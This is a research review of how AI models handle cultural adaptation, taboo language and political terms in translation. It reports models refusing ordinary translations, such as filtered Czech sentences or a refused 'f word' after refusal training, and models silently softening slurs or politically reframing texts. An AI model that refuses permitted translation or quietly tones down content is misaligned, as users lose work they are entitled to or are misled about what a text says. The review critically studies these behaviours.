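The good result for holidays is less impressive than it looks. It comes from only four items, and one was "NYE2026", a discount code that a translator should leave unchanged. Two others, New Year's Eve and Valentine's Day, are widely known. Only Labor Day poses the same sort of problem as Thanksgiving, because Mexico and many other countries celebrate it on 1 May, while the email is about late summer. The study doesn't report how the models handled the date.

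All seven models scored higher for suiting the audience than for fidelity to the content. That fits the Red Chamber finding, though raters may judge one quality more harshly than the other. A low score doesn't show whether a phrase was too literal or too free. Agreement between raters was moderate overall and weakest for puns.

The researchers removed any English notes the models had added to their translations. That makes sense for judging an advertisement, but it means the study can't show how often a model told the user about its changes.

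### Mathematics problems when adaptation is allowed

In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) did ask for adaptation, so their results show what models change when they are asked to adapt. They took 60 English problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated each one into seven languages: Hindi, Punjabi and Bengali for pupils in India, Sindhi and Urdu for pupils in Pakistan, and Sicilian and Italian for pupils in Italy. The researchers told each model that it was an elementary school teacher in the pupils' country and asked it to fit the problem to their culture, without saying what to change.

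This produced 1,260 translations, in which the researchers traced 6,489 details such as names, foods and coins. They recorded whether the model kept each detail, replaced it with a local one, made it more general, changed it into another kind of thing, or left it out. In one Sicilian version, the model changed Sharon to Carmela and her dollars to euros but kept the tooth fairy.

The models changed some kinds of detail almost every time and others hardly ever. Suchdev and Lovato score this by subtracting the share of details a model kept from the share it replaced with local ones, so +1 means the model always replaced them and −1 means it always kept them.

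| Detail | Score |
|---|---|
| Names of currencies | +0.94 |
| People's names | +0.92 |
| Food | +0.79 |
| Units of measurement | −0.06 |
| Life events, such as weddings | −0.90 |
| Roles, such as student | −0.98 |

Suchdev and Lovato see this as shallow adaptation, in which models change names and food but ignore deeper differences. However, much of what the models left unchanged made sense to keep, since students and weddings are also part of life in Pakistan. Their best example is "third-graders", which the models always kept, although Pakistani children are in "Class 3" and Italian children in "terza elementare". Even this example is uncertain, because the researchers used Google Translate to put the details back into English before comparing them, which could easily turn a correct local term into "third grade".

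The three models took the same kind of action on a detail 62.5% of the time, but all chose the same replacement or all kept the original in only 33.5% of cases. Claude replaced the most details and GPT-4.1 kept the most. When translating a problem about Sarah into Italian, one model might rename her Giulia and another Chiara. Either name is fine in a single problem, but a teacher who switches assistants will get different people and places.

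Each model also drew on a narrow range of replacements. The researchers measured variety with entropy, which is higher when a set contains more values and uses them more evenly. Entropy fell in all 21 combinations of language and model. For people's names, the average drop was 2.64 bits, equivalent to shrinking a pool of equally common names to about a sixth of its size. The prompt covers one problem at a time, so a model can't avoid names it has used in other problems. A pupil who works through a whole book of these problems may therefore keep seeing the same few names. That could give a stereotyped picture of a country even if every name is authentic, though the researchers didn't ask readers whether they saw it that way.

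Some replacements made no cultural sense. In Urdu and Sindhi, models turned an Easter egg hunt into an egg-hunting competition at Eid, a holiday that doesn't involve egg hunts. The arithmetic would have worked just as well with a plain children's game.

People speak Bengali in both India and Bangladesh. In the audit's most striking claim, Suchdev and Lovato report that models used the Bangladeshi taka in 77 of 101 mentions of currency in Bengali, although the prompt specified India. This evidence is weak because Bengali speakers in India also call the rupee *taka*, and Indian banknotes print that word in Bengali. The word alone therefore doesn't point to Bangladesh, though the taka symbol would. In addition, neither annotator knew Bengali, although they consulted colleagues about unclear cases. A better example is a problem in which a model replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla",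 the national anthem of Bangladesh.

The two annotators agreed well on a sample of the labels. But they recorded only what changed, so the audit can't show what share of the replacements a local teacher would reject.

### Too free or too literal?

Other researchers criticize models for adapting too little. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied translationese, the unnatural style that comes from following the source too closely. Models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two dedicated translation models translated 200 documents from English into Chinese and 100 from German into English. The documents were news articles, scientific papers, Wikipedia entries and social media comments. Three expert translators marked every part of the translations that was unnaturally literal.

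The researchers counted a translation as seriously affected if those stretches made up more than a fifth of it. On average, 45% of the Chinese translations and 51% of the English ones passed that threshold. In one example, a model translated "suffer" in "cats suffer night blindness" with a Chinese verb that people don't normally use for illnesses. In another, it translated a German phrase as "gain more quality of life", where an English writer would say "improve the quality of life".

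Genre probably accounts for part of the difference from the Red Chamber study, because news articles contain few proverbs to replace but plenty of sentence structures to copy. But genre can't explain why Wang and Di disagree with Yuan and colleagues, since both studies used novels.

The language pair could matter more. Chinese and Japanese share many characters and literary traditions, so a model translating between them can often copy a phrase or find a ready-made equivalent. But domestication isn't limited to Japanese. *YRC-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested translations of classical Chinese records about the Yellow River into nine languages, including English, Arabic and Russian. When models translated directly, they tended to domesticate historical terms too much or drop them. Applying the Red Chamber categories to the Chinese-to-Japanese sentences in Yuan and colleagues'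 collection would directly test whether the pair matters.

Li and colleagues used older models, which may explain some of the literalness they found. Model age doesn't explain well why the two studies of novels disagree, because both tested models of about the same age from DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current assistants could behave differently.

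The findings differ mainly because the researchers measured different things. Wang and Di looked at what happened to a cultural expression, Yuan and colleagues compared whole sentences, and Li and colleagues marked awkward phrasing. If a model turns "he has become a hot bun" into "he has become popular" but otherwise follows the Chinese word order, it has domesticated the image, preserved the basic meaning as a semantic translation should, and perhaps produced an unnatural sentence.

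The Red Chamber translations contain both faults. In one passage, a girl says she has a grave for fallen flowers in an out-of-the-way corner. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini called it a "distorted" corner and Gemini a "strange" one, because the Chinese word can also mean "misshapen". In the translation by one of Alibaba's models, she visits a grave in an odd corner. Yet GPT-4.1 and Gemini were the models that replaced the bun with an octopus.

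In these examples, models tend to replace an image when the target language has a common phrase for the same idea, and to copy the wording when they miss that it is figurative. Nobody has tested this on a large sample, but it would explain most of the results. Readers can notice copied wording more easily than a replaced image. A Japanese reader may wonder about a distorted corner, but has no reason to suspect that the octopus replaced a bun in the original.

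### Causes in training

The best-tested cause of literal phrasing is the example translations that developers use in fine-tuning, the later stage of training. Li and colleagues had experts check 500 examples from a widely used set and found that over a third were seriously affected by translationese.

They then trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on improved data. In one experiment, an AI model first polished the example translations, and in another, a model filtered out the unnatural ones. Both changes made the trained models' translations more natural. When GPT-4 polished its own translations, the share with serious translationese fell from 43% to 25%, which suggests that models can already write better than they translate.

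This is good evidence that literal examples produce literal translations, at least in small models. The companies behind the main assistants don't publish their fine-tuning data, so outsiders can't check how much this effect matters in those assistants. The effect also can't explain why the same models remove a bun when they translate.

Translated text can also affect models in the earlier stage, when they learn from ordinary text. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small English models on web text that another model had translated from 24 languages, and tested whether they preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. With a gigabyte of training text, a model trained on native English chose correctly 75.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for text translated from Swedish and 70.9% for text translated from Arabic. Models generally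 did better when the source language's grammar was more like that of English.

The experiment shows that models pick up habits from translated text, and that these habits vary with the text's original language. But the models learned only English and didn't translate anything. The idea that translated web pages make a large assistant translate too literally is still conjecture.

Another proposed cause is the dominance of English. Tenzer and colleagues argue from earlier research that models trained mainly on English lean towards English ways of organizing a conversation. They therefore expect an English prompt without further instructions to produce Japanese that doesn't follow Japanese conventions. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for signs of this in text that models wrote directly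 in other languages. They trained a classifier to tell native writing from human translations, and it labelled 60% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's German texts as translated.

One possible reason is that the model does much of its processing in something close to English. Another is that it learned from German text that people or machines had translated. Valentini and colleagues say their results can't separate the two.

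Missing knowledge probably causes some of the domestication. When Huang and colleagues gave models an expert's explanation in modern Chinese alongside the classical text, the models kept many more of the historical terms. A model that doesn't recognize an ancient official title may fall back on a vague word such as "official", which can look like a choice made for the reader. But knowledge isn't always enough. Yuan and colleagues found that models sometimes picked the right translation of an item in a multiple-choice question and still translated it badly in a sentence.

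The last explanation is that developers commonly train assistants further on people's judgements of which answers are better, and people may favour fluent ones. Valentini and colleagues suggest that this training removes only the faults people notice. The models they tested mostly avoided strange words, but used common ones such as *auch* ("also") at rates closer to those in translated German than in native German. A native speaker who checked a small sample of sentences didn't identify any of Gemini's German as translated.

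A preference for fluency could also encourage domestication, since a familiar idiom reads more smoothly than the name of an unfamiliar bun followed by a note in brackets. The Red Chamber scores give this some indirect support. Professors gave Ito's translation 4.52 for readability, but students gave it only 3.70, lower than they gave some of the models. In interviews, the students said they valued easy reading, while the professors wanted a style that suited the period. If the people whose judgements shape assistants share the students' preference, training would favour domestication.

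None of these studies tests that idea. A developer could test it by having a model translate the Red Chamber passages before and after preference training, then counting how many of the Chinese images each translation keeps.

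## Do AI translators soften language or shift political framing?

When an assistant replaces a Chinese idiom about a bun with a Japanese one about an octopus, the translation loses some colour but still conveys that everyone wants the man. Other changes can do more harm. If a threat is toned down, the reader may underestimate the danger, and a reader who sees "terrorist" where the author wrote "militant" will misjudge the author's politics. Few people expect either change when they ask for a plain translation. The evidence that models soften language is fairly good, though most of it comes from paraphrase. The evidence that they shift political framing is weaker, and later research has misreported part of it.

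### Softened swearing and slurs

A 2025 study examined how Veed-AI, an automatic subtitling tool, handled sexual, scatological and religious taboo expressions in its Arabic subtitles for one English-language film. The tool mainly understated the expressions or left them out, and the omissions made the dialogue less emphatic. It also translated some word for word where that made no sense, and spelled others out in Arabic letters, so viewers could not understand them.

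It is unclear from the subtitles why the tool softened the language. Human subtitlers often tone down swearing for Arabic-speaking audiences too, and software trained on their work may do the same. Subtitles also have to be short, and a swear word is easy to cut.

Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, avoided these complications by working only in English. They collected 599 expressions from dictionaries of slang and taboo language, with an emphasis on slurs against Black people, gay people, transgender people and women. They found 23,347 sentences on the web that contained these expressions, and prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each sentence three times, without asking it to make anything milder.

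Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics rated a sample of the originals and paraphrases as formal or polite (1), informal (2), derogatory (3) or taboo (4). They did not know which texts were originals and which were paraphrases.

| Level of the original | Paraphrases at the same level | Average change in level |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
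| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.70 |

Part of the drop comes from the scale itself, because a taboo sentence can only stay at that level or move down. But informal sentences could have moved either way, and on average they became more polite. A statistical test showed that the shifts between levels were far more lopsided than chance would explain.

One of the originals opens with a homophobic slur as a greeting and asks whether a sexual act carries a risk of HIV. All three paraphrases keep the question, and one keeps the crude description of the act. Two replace the slur with "individual" and the third drops it. Readers of Dan Savage's American advice column used the same greeting in the 1990s, at his invitation. If the sentence comes from that column, the slur was a shared joke, and "Hello, individual" loses the original's warmth along with the offensive word.

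GPT-4o-mini refused outright in 232 of 70,041 attempts, or about once in 300, but the raters placed 84% of the paraphrases of taboo sentences at a milder level. Counting only refusals would miss this softening.

### What paraphrase shows about translation

GPT-4o-mini tended to use milder words when paraphrasing. Translation also involves choosing how strong the wording should be, so it is reasonable to suspect that the model softens language there too.

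The experiment can't show how often this happens, though. Asking a model to paraphrase invites changes of style that asking it to translate does not. Slurs also rarely have exact synonyms, so a model that avoids repeating one will usually change its force, whereas another language may have an equally offensive word. Ferrara and colleagues tested one small model from 2024 on slurs rather than on the ordinary criticism in a manager's email. A direct test would have current models translate the same sentences and bilingual raters judge both versions.

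*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, offers some indirect evidence about translation. To detect toxic comments in languages with few detection tools, the researchers translated comments into English with four systems, including GPT-4o and NLLB-200, and ran English-language detectors on the results. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and detector separated toxic comments from harmless ones better than the best ready-made detector that read the original. This comparison excludes detectors trained on similar comments.

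The translations must therefore have kept much of the toxicity. But the researchers' measure depends only on whether toxic comments score higher than harmless ones. If a translator made every insult somewhat milder and left the harmless comments unchanged, the measure might hardly change.

### How safety training could cause softening and refusal

Developers train assistants not to produce hateful, obscene or dangerous text. If raters mark down offensive wording wherever it appears, the model can learn to choose milder words, even when it is translating someone else's harsh ones.

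Developers also train models on harmful requests paired with refusals. A model may learn from these to treat slurs or mentions of explosives as signs of a bad request, and so refuse to translate a message the user only wants to read.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the outcome depended on the training material. The researchers trained two copies of the reasoning model s1.1-32B on different sets of about 1,000 harmful questions. One set's responses reasoned at length before answering, while the other's contained the thought "I should not answer this question!" followed by a refusal. The researchers then asked the original model and both copies for "the f word" in Spanish.

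- The original model answered *follar*.
- The copy trained on long reasoning said that Spanish had no direct equivalent, but listed several swear words, including *joder*.
- The copy trained on short refusals declined to translate the word because it was offensive.

The researchers suggest that the second answer reflects a loss of ability, since that copy also did worse on mathematics and science tests. That interpretation is a little harsh, because *joder* is a good translation of the English word even though it doesn't begin with F. Only the third version gave the user nothing useful. The example covers one question about one word, so it illustrates how safety training could alter a translation but not how often it does.

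Softening may come from the training data as well as from safety training. Models learn from human translations that are already softened, and from edited text that contains little swearing. Researchers could compare a model's translations before and after safety training, but developers usually combine that training with general training in following instructions, so the two effects are hard to separate.

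### Refusals to translate

In older models, a refusal could depend on the target language. In *MultiSlav*, Kot, Koszowski and colleagues (2025) used the March 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2 to translate 997 sentences from a standard test set in every direction between Czech, English, Polish, Slovak and Slovene. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of the translations, and PaLM-2 for 0.12%. The blocked sentences touched on subjects such as racial stereotypes, sex, drugs and explosives. The English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated into Polish, but a content filter blocked the Czech translation. Google Translate skipped none of the sentences.

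A filter that checks the finished translation could explain this, since the Czech and Polish versions use different words. A news editor who had tested the system in Polish would still have had no reason to expect gaps in Czech.

These percentages come from a general test set, and toxic comments are a harder test. The Meta researchers found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from their own company, refused to translate toxic comments often enough to worry them, because a detector can't judge a comment that hasn't been translated. The refusal rates differed so much across 17 languages that the researchers plotted them on three separate scales.

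The researchers then trained the model further on examples of translation, and the refusal rate fell in every language. People checked a sample of apparent refusals in five languages and found that the retrained model had translated every one. They also found that the automatic refusal detector was less reliable in some languages. All the German and Thai cases it had flagged were real refusals, but only 40% of the Levantine Arabic cases were, so the original refusal rate in Levantine Arabic was probably lower than measured.

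Translation training probably helps because the model sees many texts for which the right response is simply a translation. But further training can weaken a model's safety training in general, and the researchers didn't report whether the new version was more likely to help with harmful requests. A lower refusal rate also doesn't show that the translations kept the full force of the comments.

There is less evidence about current assistants. *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*, a report from the GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, describes models that "routinely refuse to translate a mainstream news article", but it gives no rates and doesn't name the models. Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, found few refusals among eight recent models, with DeepSeek v4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refusing most often. But they had the models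 translate recipes, which contain nothing offensive.

### Is an open refusal better than a milder translation?

Suppose a woman receives a message in a language she can't read, in which a former business partner threatens to break her legs. If an assistant tells her that he is very angry and wants to settle things, she has no reason to look further. A refusal to translate would be annoying, but she would know that she hadn't read the message, and she could ask a friend or try another program. It would also suggest that the message contains something nasty.

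Refusing to translate also does serious harm, because it withholds the harmless parts of a text along with the offensive ones. A nurse whose patient swears a lot while describing his chest pain would much rather have a polite translation than none. GDELT Project's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation* argues that refusals intended to reduce harm to society end up increasing it. Speakers of a language that few other tools handle may have no other program to try.

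These are good arguments against refusing, but they don't justify softening in secret. If the nurse knows that the assistant has removed the swearing, she can rely on the polite version just as well. The woman with the threatening message needs to know how strong the words are, and so does anyone collecting evidence of harassment. If an assistant could only refuse or silently soften, refusing would be safer for them but worse for the nurse. An assistant that can't tell which kind of user it has should at least disclose any softening.

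An AI translator can usually translate offensive text at full strength and warn the user that it is offensive. Translating an insult for someone is different from insulting them, and some developers make this distinction in their rules.

A refusal also protects people only if somebody sees it. When software translates thousands of comments or subtitles in one batch, an empty result may become a missing line. GPT-3.5 returned empty responses of this kind for blocked sentences.

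### The recipe experiment

Gorovaia and colleagues tested whether one politically charged word would reveal a model's assumptions during a harmless task. They asked models to translate recipes, referring to the target language only through one of four words: aggressor, enemy, coloniser or neighbour. They treated "neighbour" as the neutral comparison.

The researchers wrote the requests in 16 languages, with English as a baseline. The languages included Ukrainian, Russian, Hebrew, Arabic, Armenian, Azerbaijani, Hindi, Irish and Thai, and Traditional and Simplified Chinese counted separately. Each language was paired with a recipe for a national dish, such as borscht for Ukrainian and shakshuka for Hebrew, and a pancake recipe with no national association. The recipes were always in English.

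The eight models came from the United States, China and France. They produced 15,680 responses, but that total overstates the size of the experiment. The researchers ran each of the 1,568 combinations of model and request ten times, at a setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible.

The models often chose a target language without asking which one the user meant. In some cases all eight chose the same one: Russian for requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani; Arabic for requests in Hebrew; Spanish for Portuguese; and Lao for Thai. Russian was by far the most common choice overall, and it was more common when the topic was pancakes than when it was national dishes. None of the models favoured the language of its developer's country.

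The models differed much more in how many guesses they made. The table shows how many different pairs of request and target languages appear in each model's translations.

| Model | Developer's country | Language pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 11 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 25 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | China | 35 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | United States | 39 |
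| DeepSeek v4 Flash | China | 41 |
| GLM-5 | China | 42 |

Claude and GPT-5 have low numbers partly because they translated less often, and they were the most likely to ask the user to name the language. Mistral Large, the French model, also made few guesses, and its behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the request. When the request mentioned an aggressor, it translated from Spanish and Portuguese into Russian, although the Spanish requests represented Costa Rica and the Portuguese ones Brazil. It hardly translated at all when the request mentioned a coloniser.

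Some models explained their choices, usually by referring to a war, an occupation or colonial rule. The paper's results support the claim that Qwen resolved the conflicts silently, but not the abstract's broader claim that the Chinese models did. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM-5 were among the models that gave reasons most often. GPT-5 and Claude tended to give vague reasons.

The experiment shows that a model may make a political guess when it could have asked a question. It doesn't show that politics changes the content of a translation, because the researchers recorded only which language a model chose, not how it worded the recipe. The requests also had no correct answer, and few people would ask for a translation this way. The researchers describe the study as exploratory, report no statistical tests, and used another AI model, GPT-4o, to label the responses. Still, the agreement on Russian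 is hard to attribute to chance.

### Contested terms in Hebrew and English

In *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation*, Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky (2026) had ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 translate politically sensitive texts between Hebrew and English. They examined the wording, including terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria", the Israeli government's name for most of the West Bank.

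ChatGPT-4 shifted the political framing of texts to the left when it translated from Hebrew into English, and to the right when it translated from English into Hebrew. Claude and Gemini stayed closer to the source texts.

The reversal fits better with ChatGPT-4 choosing the most usual term in the target language than with it imposing one political view on every text. International news in English often uses "militant" and "West Bank", while "terrorist" and "Judea and Samaria" are much more common in Hebrew. If so, ChatGPT-4 was domesticating the politics of the text, as other models domesticate proverbs and as NHK's subtitling software did when it used the Chinese name for the Senkaku Islands.

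Other studies have found similar effects. Gorovaia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bryan Li, Samar Haider and Chris Callison-Burch, which found that models tend to favour the territorial claims of the country whose language the user writes in. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' answers to political questions were most left-wing and libertarian in English, and closer to the centre or the right in languages such as Turkish and Romanian. But those models were giving their own answers, whereas a translator has a source text to follow, which ought to limit the effect.

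### A Ukrainian statement in two languages

In May 2019, dozens of Ukrainian campaign groups, think tanks and activists published a statement listing "red lines" for the new president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, gave the English version to ChatGPT 5.2 in two separate conversations, one in Russian and one in Ukrainian. In each, he asked the model to translate the statement, then analyse its political meaning, then describe its signatories.

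The two analyses gave the same facts, such as the date and Zelensky's 73% share of the vote, but described the signatories differently. The Russian analysis called them a "quasi-elite" that practised "ideological supervision". The Ukrainian analysis called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" and their statement an example of "normative restraint" of those in power. Smirnov points out that the Russian analysis echoes Russian state media's descriptions of Ukrainian campaign groups. He thinks the difference most likely arose because the model learned from different sources in each language.

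Gorovaia and colleagues cite this as evidence that a translation of the document can make the signatories look more or less legitimate. Smirnov did ask for translations, but all the differences he reports are in the analyses. A model could translate the statement accurately in both languages and then slant its commentary. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center published the statement in Russian and Ukrainian as well as English, so a researcher could compare ChatGPT's translations with the published versions.

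The finding about analysis is tentative. Smirnov ran one conversation in each language, and he acknowledges that some of the difference could be random variation between answers. He was also the only person to interpret the wording. The Ukrainian answer called the statement a "political declaration of conditions of loyalty", which he considers fairly neutral but many readers would find critical. He also considers whether the model was properly adapting its vocabulary to each group of readers, and leaves open whether it should.

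The result still matters for translation, because many people who use an assistant to translate a text then ask what it means. Someone who asks in Russian could receive an accurate translation followed by a hostile explanation, and assume that both reflect what the document says.

### When a language has no neutral word

Sometimes a translator can't avoid taking a side. Russian has two ways to say "in Ukraine". *Na Ukraine* is the traditional form and the one Russian officials use. *V Ukraine* follows the usual pattern for countries, and the Ukrainian government has asked for it since the 1990s. English has one phrase for both, so anyone who translates it into Russian has to choose, and many readers will see the choice as political. A translator can sometimes avoid choosing by writing "on the territory of Ukraine", but this sounds stiff and official if repeated.

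Human translators have the same difficulty. *Contested naming practices in the Palestinian–Israeli conflict* examines how government bodies, other organizations and news media translated two political plans containing disputed names. Like NHK, such institutions can set a policy to decide which names to use.

Comparing several translations of the same sentence helps show whether a shift in meaning comes from the model or the language. If every competent translator uses a loaded term, the language probably lacks a closer equivalent, but if some translators find one, the others could have used it too. By this test, most of ChatGPT-4's shifts between Hebrew and English were avoidable, because Claude and Gemini stayed closer to the source when translating between the same languages. English has both "terrorist" and "militant", and Hebrew has a term for "West Bank". "Militant" is harder to translate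 into Hebrew, because the usual word in the Israeli press is closer to "terrorist" and the word for "armed man" loses the political meaning.

A model's word choice can reflect limited skill in a language as well as habit. Models have far less Hebrew than English in their training data, which Levit and colleagues also discuss. A model that hasn't learned the less common term will use the common one, whatever political associations that term has.

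### How consistent political shifts are, and where they come from

Political effects vary between models. Only one of Levit's three models shifted strongly, and in the recipe experiment Claude produced about a quarter as many language pairs as GLM-5. Smirnov tested only one model. None of these studies measures what percentage of politically sensitive sentences a given assistant will change.

GDELT reports much more drastic changes. It describes Kremlin statements that were translated as praise for the Ukrainian government, and translations with unmarked comments calling the speaker's claims false. Either would be a serious failure, because a reader would attribute the model's opinions to the speaker. GDELT also objects when a model turns "Biden" into "US President Biden" or "Bidenomics" into "President Biden's economic policies". Subtitlers often add explanations like the first, but the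 second can remove the mockery from an attack. GDELT doesn't report how often any of these changes occur.

Researchers also disagree about which stage of training causes political bias. *On the Political Fairness of Multilingual Large Language Models* studied translations of speeches by politicians from several parties. It found that a finished model's translation quality was related to how predictable such text was for the original model, before any training as an assistant. The paper concludes that political bias comes from the text a model first learns from, and that later training hardly affects it. Gorovaia and colleagues, by contrast, cite a 2026 paper by Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent that traces much of models' geopolitical bias to later training.

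Both could be right, because they measured different things. A model may translate one party's speeches less well because it was trained on fewer like them, without slanting them politically. The opinions it expresses about countries may still come mostly from later training. If so, more varied training text would improve translations of the underrepresented party's speeches but wouldn't necessarily stop a model from adding its own comments to a speech.

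*ETHICA-MT*, by Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, presents a set of tests for which ethical approach a model takes by default when a translator's duties conflict, and whether it can follow a different one on request. They point out that researchers had not examined this systematically. New tests are also needed because the three models in the Hebrew study are several generations old. That study's most durable result is that two of the models stayed fairly close to the source, which shows that a model can translate a political text without shifting its politics far in either direction.

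## How well do instructions control the degree of adaptation?

A user who dislikes a model's default behaviour can tell it who will read the translation and why, as a client does in a translation brief. Researchers have good evidence that this moves the tone in the requested direction, but much less evidence that the model leaves everything else unchanged.

### Scoring tone and meaning separately

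Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, gave models 504 English sentences from sources such as conversations, social media posts, stories and how-to articles. Each sentence came with notes on its setting and register. Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned each set of notes into an instruction of one to three sentences, which the researchers lightly edited. One instruction specified a casual, sarcastic chat message between female friends.

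The models translated every sentence into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, once with the instruction and once without. The main tests used four Google Gemma models, with 4, 12, 27 and 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers repeated the main comparisons with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and ran the 27-billion-parameter Gemma on a second collection of texts in more than 50 languages.

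Gemini 3 Flash gave each translation two scores from 0 to 100. The translation rating measures how much of the source's meaning the translation preserves. A score of 33 means some of it, 66 means most of it, and 100 means a perfect translation. Adaptedness measures how well the translation fits the tone and situation described in the instruction. As a check, one native speaker of each language scored 160 translations.

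One of these native speakers gave a Khmer translation 100 for meaning and 50 for adaptedness, commenting "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh". Khmer has an elaborate system of honorifics, so a translator can convey the meaning accurately and still address somebody too bluntly. The native speakers' two scores usually rose and fell together, but they differed by more than 20 points for 12% of translations, and for 21% of those from conversations.

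### How much the instructions helped

For the three larger Gemma models, instructions raised adaptedness by 10.2 points on average and the translation rating by 2.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, included in one comparison, gained 10.4 points in adaptedness and 3.7 in translation rating.

Informal writing benefited most. With the 27-billion-parameter model, adaptedness rose by 16.5 points for conversations and 14.8 for social media comments, but only 2.5 for how-to articles. It hardly changed for news in the second collection. Merx and colleagues suggest that models default to the fairly formal style of most written text. If so, describing the tone would help a lot when translating a message to a friend but little when translating a press release.

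The smallest model often couldn't handle the extra text in the prompt. With instructions, 45.5% of its Javanese outputs were complete failures, such as a translation into Indonesian or a reply to a question it should have translated, compared with 7% without instructions. Training the small model on a larger one's translations reduced the failure rate to 4%.

### Does the better tone cost any accuracy?

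The meaning score rose too, possibly because Gemini was given the instruction while scoring meaning and marked down stiff translations for inaccuracy when the real fault was their tone. Merx and colleagues tested this on the 27-billion-parameter model by hiding some of the material from the judge. The table shows how much instructions changed each score.

| Score | What the judge saw besides the translation | French | Khmer |
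|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | English sentence and instruction | +2.4 | +1.2 |
| Meaning | English sentence only | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| Adaptedness | English sentence and instruction | +9.3 | +7.9 |
| Adaptedness | Instruction only | +12.7 | +7.2 |

When the judge is no longer told what tone to expect, the improvement in adaptedness remains, but the improvement in meaning becomes a small loss. In French, most of this change comes from the translations made without instructions, whose meaning score rose from 95.0 to 98.7.

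It isn't clear which of the two meaning scores to trust. A judge who doesn't know that a speaker is being sarcastic may mistake a good sarcastic translation for an inaccurate one. The researchers also had no human ratings made under the same restriction, so they treat the loss as a bound on their result rather than a replacement for it.

In one of their examples, the model without instructions translated "I am glad that you agree" into a formal French sentence with the same meaning. With the instruction about sarcastic friends, it wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement" (roughly, "Oh great, so you agree after all"). The tone is right, but *finalement* suggests that the friend disagreed at first, which isn't in the English. A reader would need the rest of the chat to tell whether that is a fair reading or an invention.

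Instructions can also improve accuracy. In one example, a model translated the opening sentence of an English fairy tale about a husband and wife into Javanese. It called them a man and a woman in its plain translation, but a married couple when given an instruction about fairy tales.

My best reading of the numbers would be a cost of somewhere between nothing and about three points.

An average loss this small can still include serious changes. A loss of three points could come from trivial slips throughout or from about one sentence in thirty losing its meaning entirely.

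The study also can't show whether models stop adapting at the right point. The researchers asked Gemini for instructions that specify the setting, audience and tone, not for limits on what the translator may change. A translation that adapts more than the user wanted loses points only if the judge decides it misses the requested tone or the meaning.

Google made the main translation models, the model that drafted the instructions and the judge, so the judge's scores could be biased towards the instructed versions. The similar results for Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.4 make this less worrying, though Gemini judged those too. Gemini's adaptedness scores correlated strongly with the native speaker's in French (0.82) but only moderately in Khmer (0.54).

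### Describing the situation or naming the tone

A user can describe a situation ("this is a conversation between two friends") or ask for a tone ("use casual language"). Merx and colleagues tested each part of their instructions alone. In French, Indonesian and Ukrainian, describing the situation gave 69% to 86% of the full instruction's benefit. In Javanese it gave only 42%, while asking for a tone gave 79%. The model could apparently infer how friends talk from the situation in the languages most common in its training data, but it needed more explicit instructions in Javanese.

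When a prompt only describes the situation, the model chooses the register, and users may not expect its choice. In a separate test of formality, the researchers described two people who had just met on a public discussion forum. The model used formal language in 89.8% of the Hindi translations that could be scored, but in only 7.4% of the German ones. They think it was following local customs, since Germans often address strangers online informally. A user would probably want that, but one who needs formal German should ask for it explicitly.

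Other ways of conveying the purpose worked less well than instructions. For the 12-billion-parameter model, five examples of similar translations raised adaptedness by 2.9 points, compared with 11.1 for an instruction. Showing the model the whole paragraph made its translations slightly worse. Larger models got 71% to 80% of the benefit of the researchers' instructions when they first used the paragraph to write an instruction for themselves. This could help people who never write a brief, but the model is then following its own guess about what they want.

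### Workplace emails in Japanese

Tenzer and colleagues also had native speakers judge the results of their three prompts on five fictional emails to a supervisor, written by Americans at a large technology company. The senders ask for more time, decline an event outside working hours, disagree with a timeline, apologize for wrong data, and thank the supervisor for approving a proposal.

GPT-4.5 translated each email with all three prompts: the plain request, the one that named the reader and asked for a polite tone, and the one that added the etiquette lesson.

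Fifty native Japanese speakers, recruited online, rated all 15 translations on seven-point scales. They judged whether the politeness, directness and formality suited the situation, and how willing they would be to go along with the email.

| Prompt | Appropriateness | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Translate only | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Reader and tone | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Reader, tone and etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

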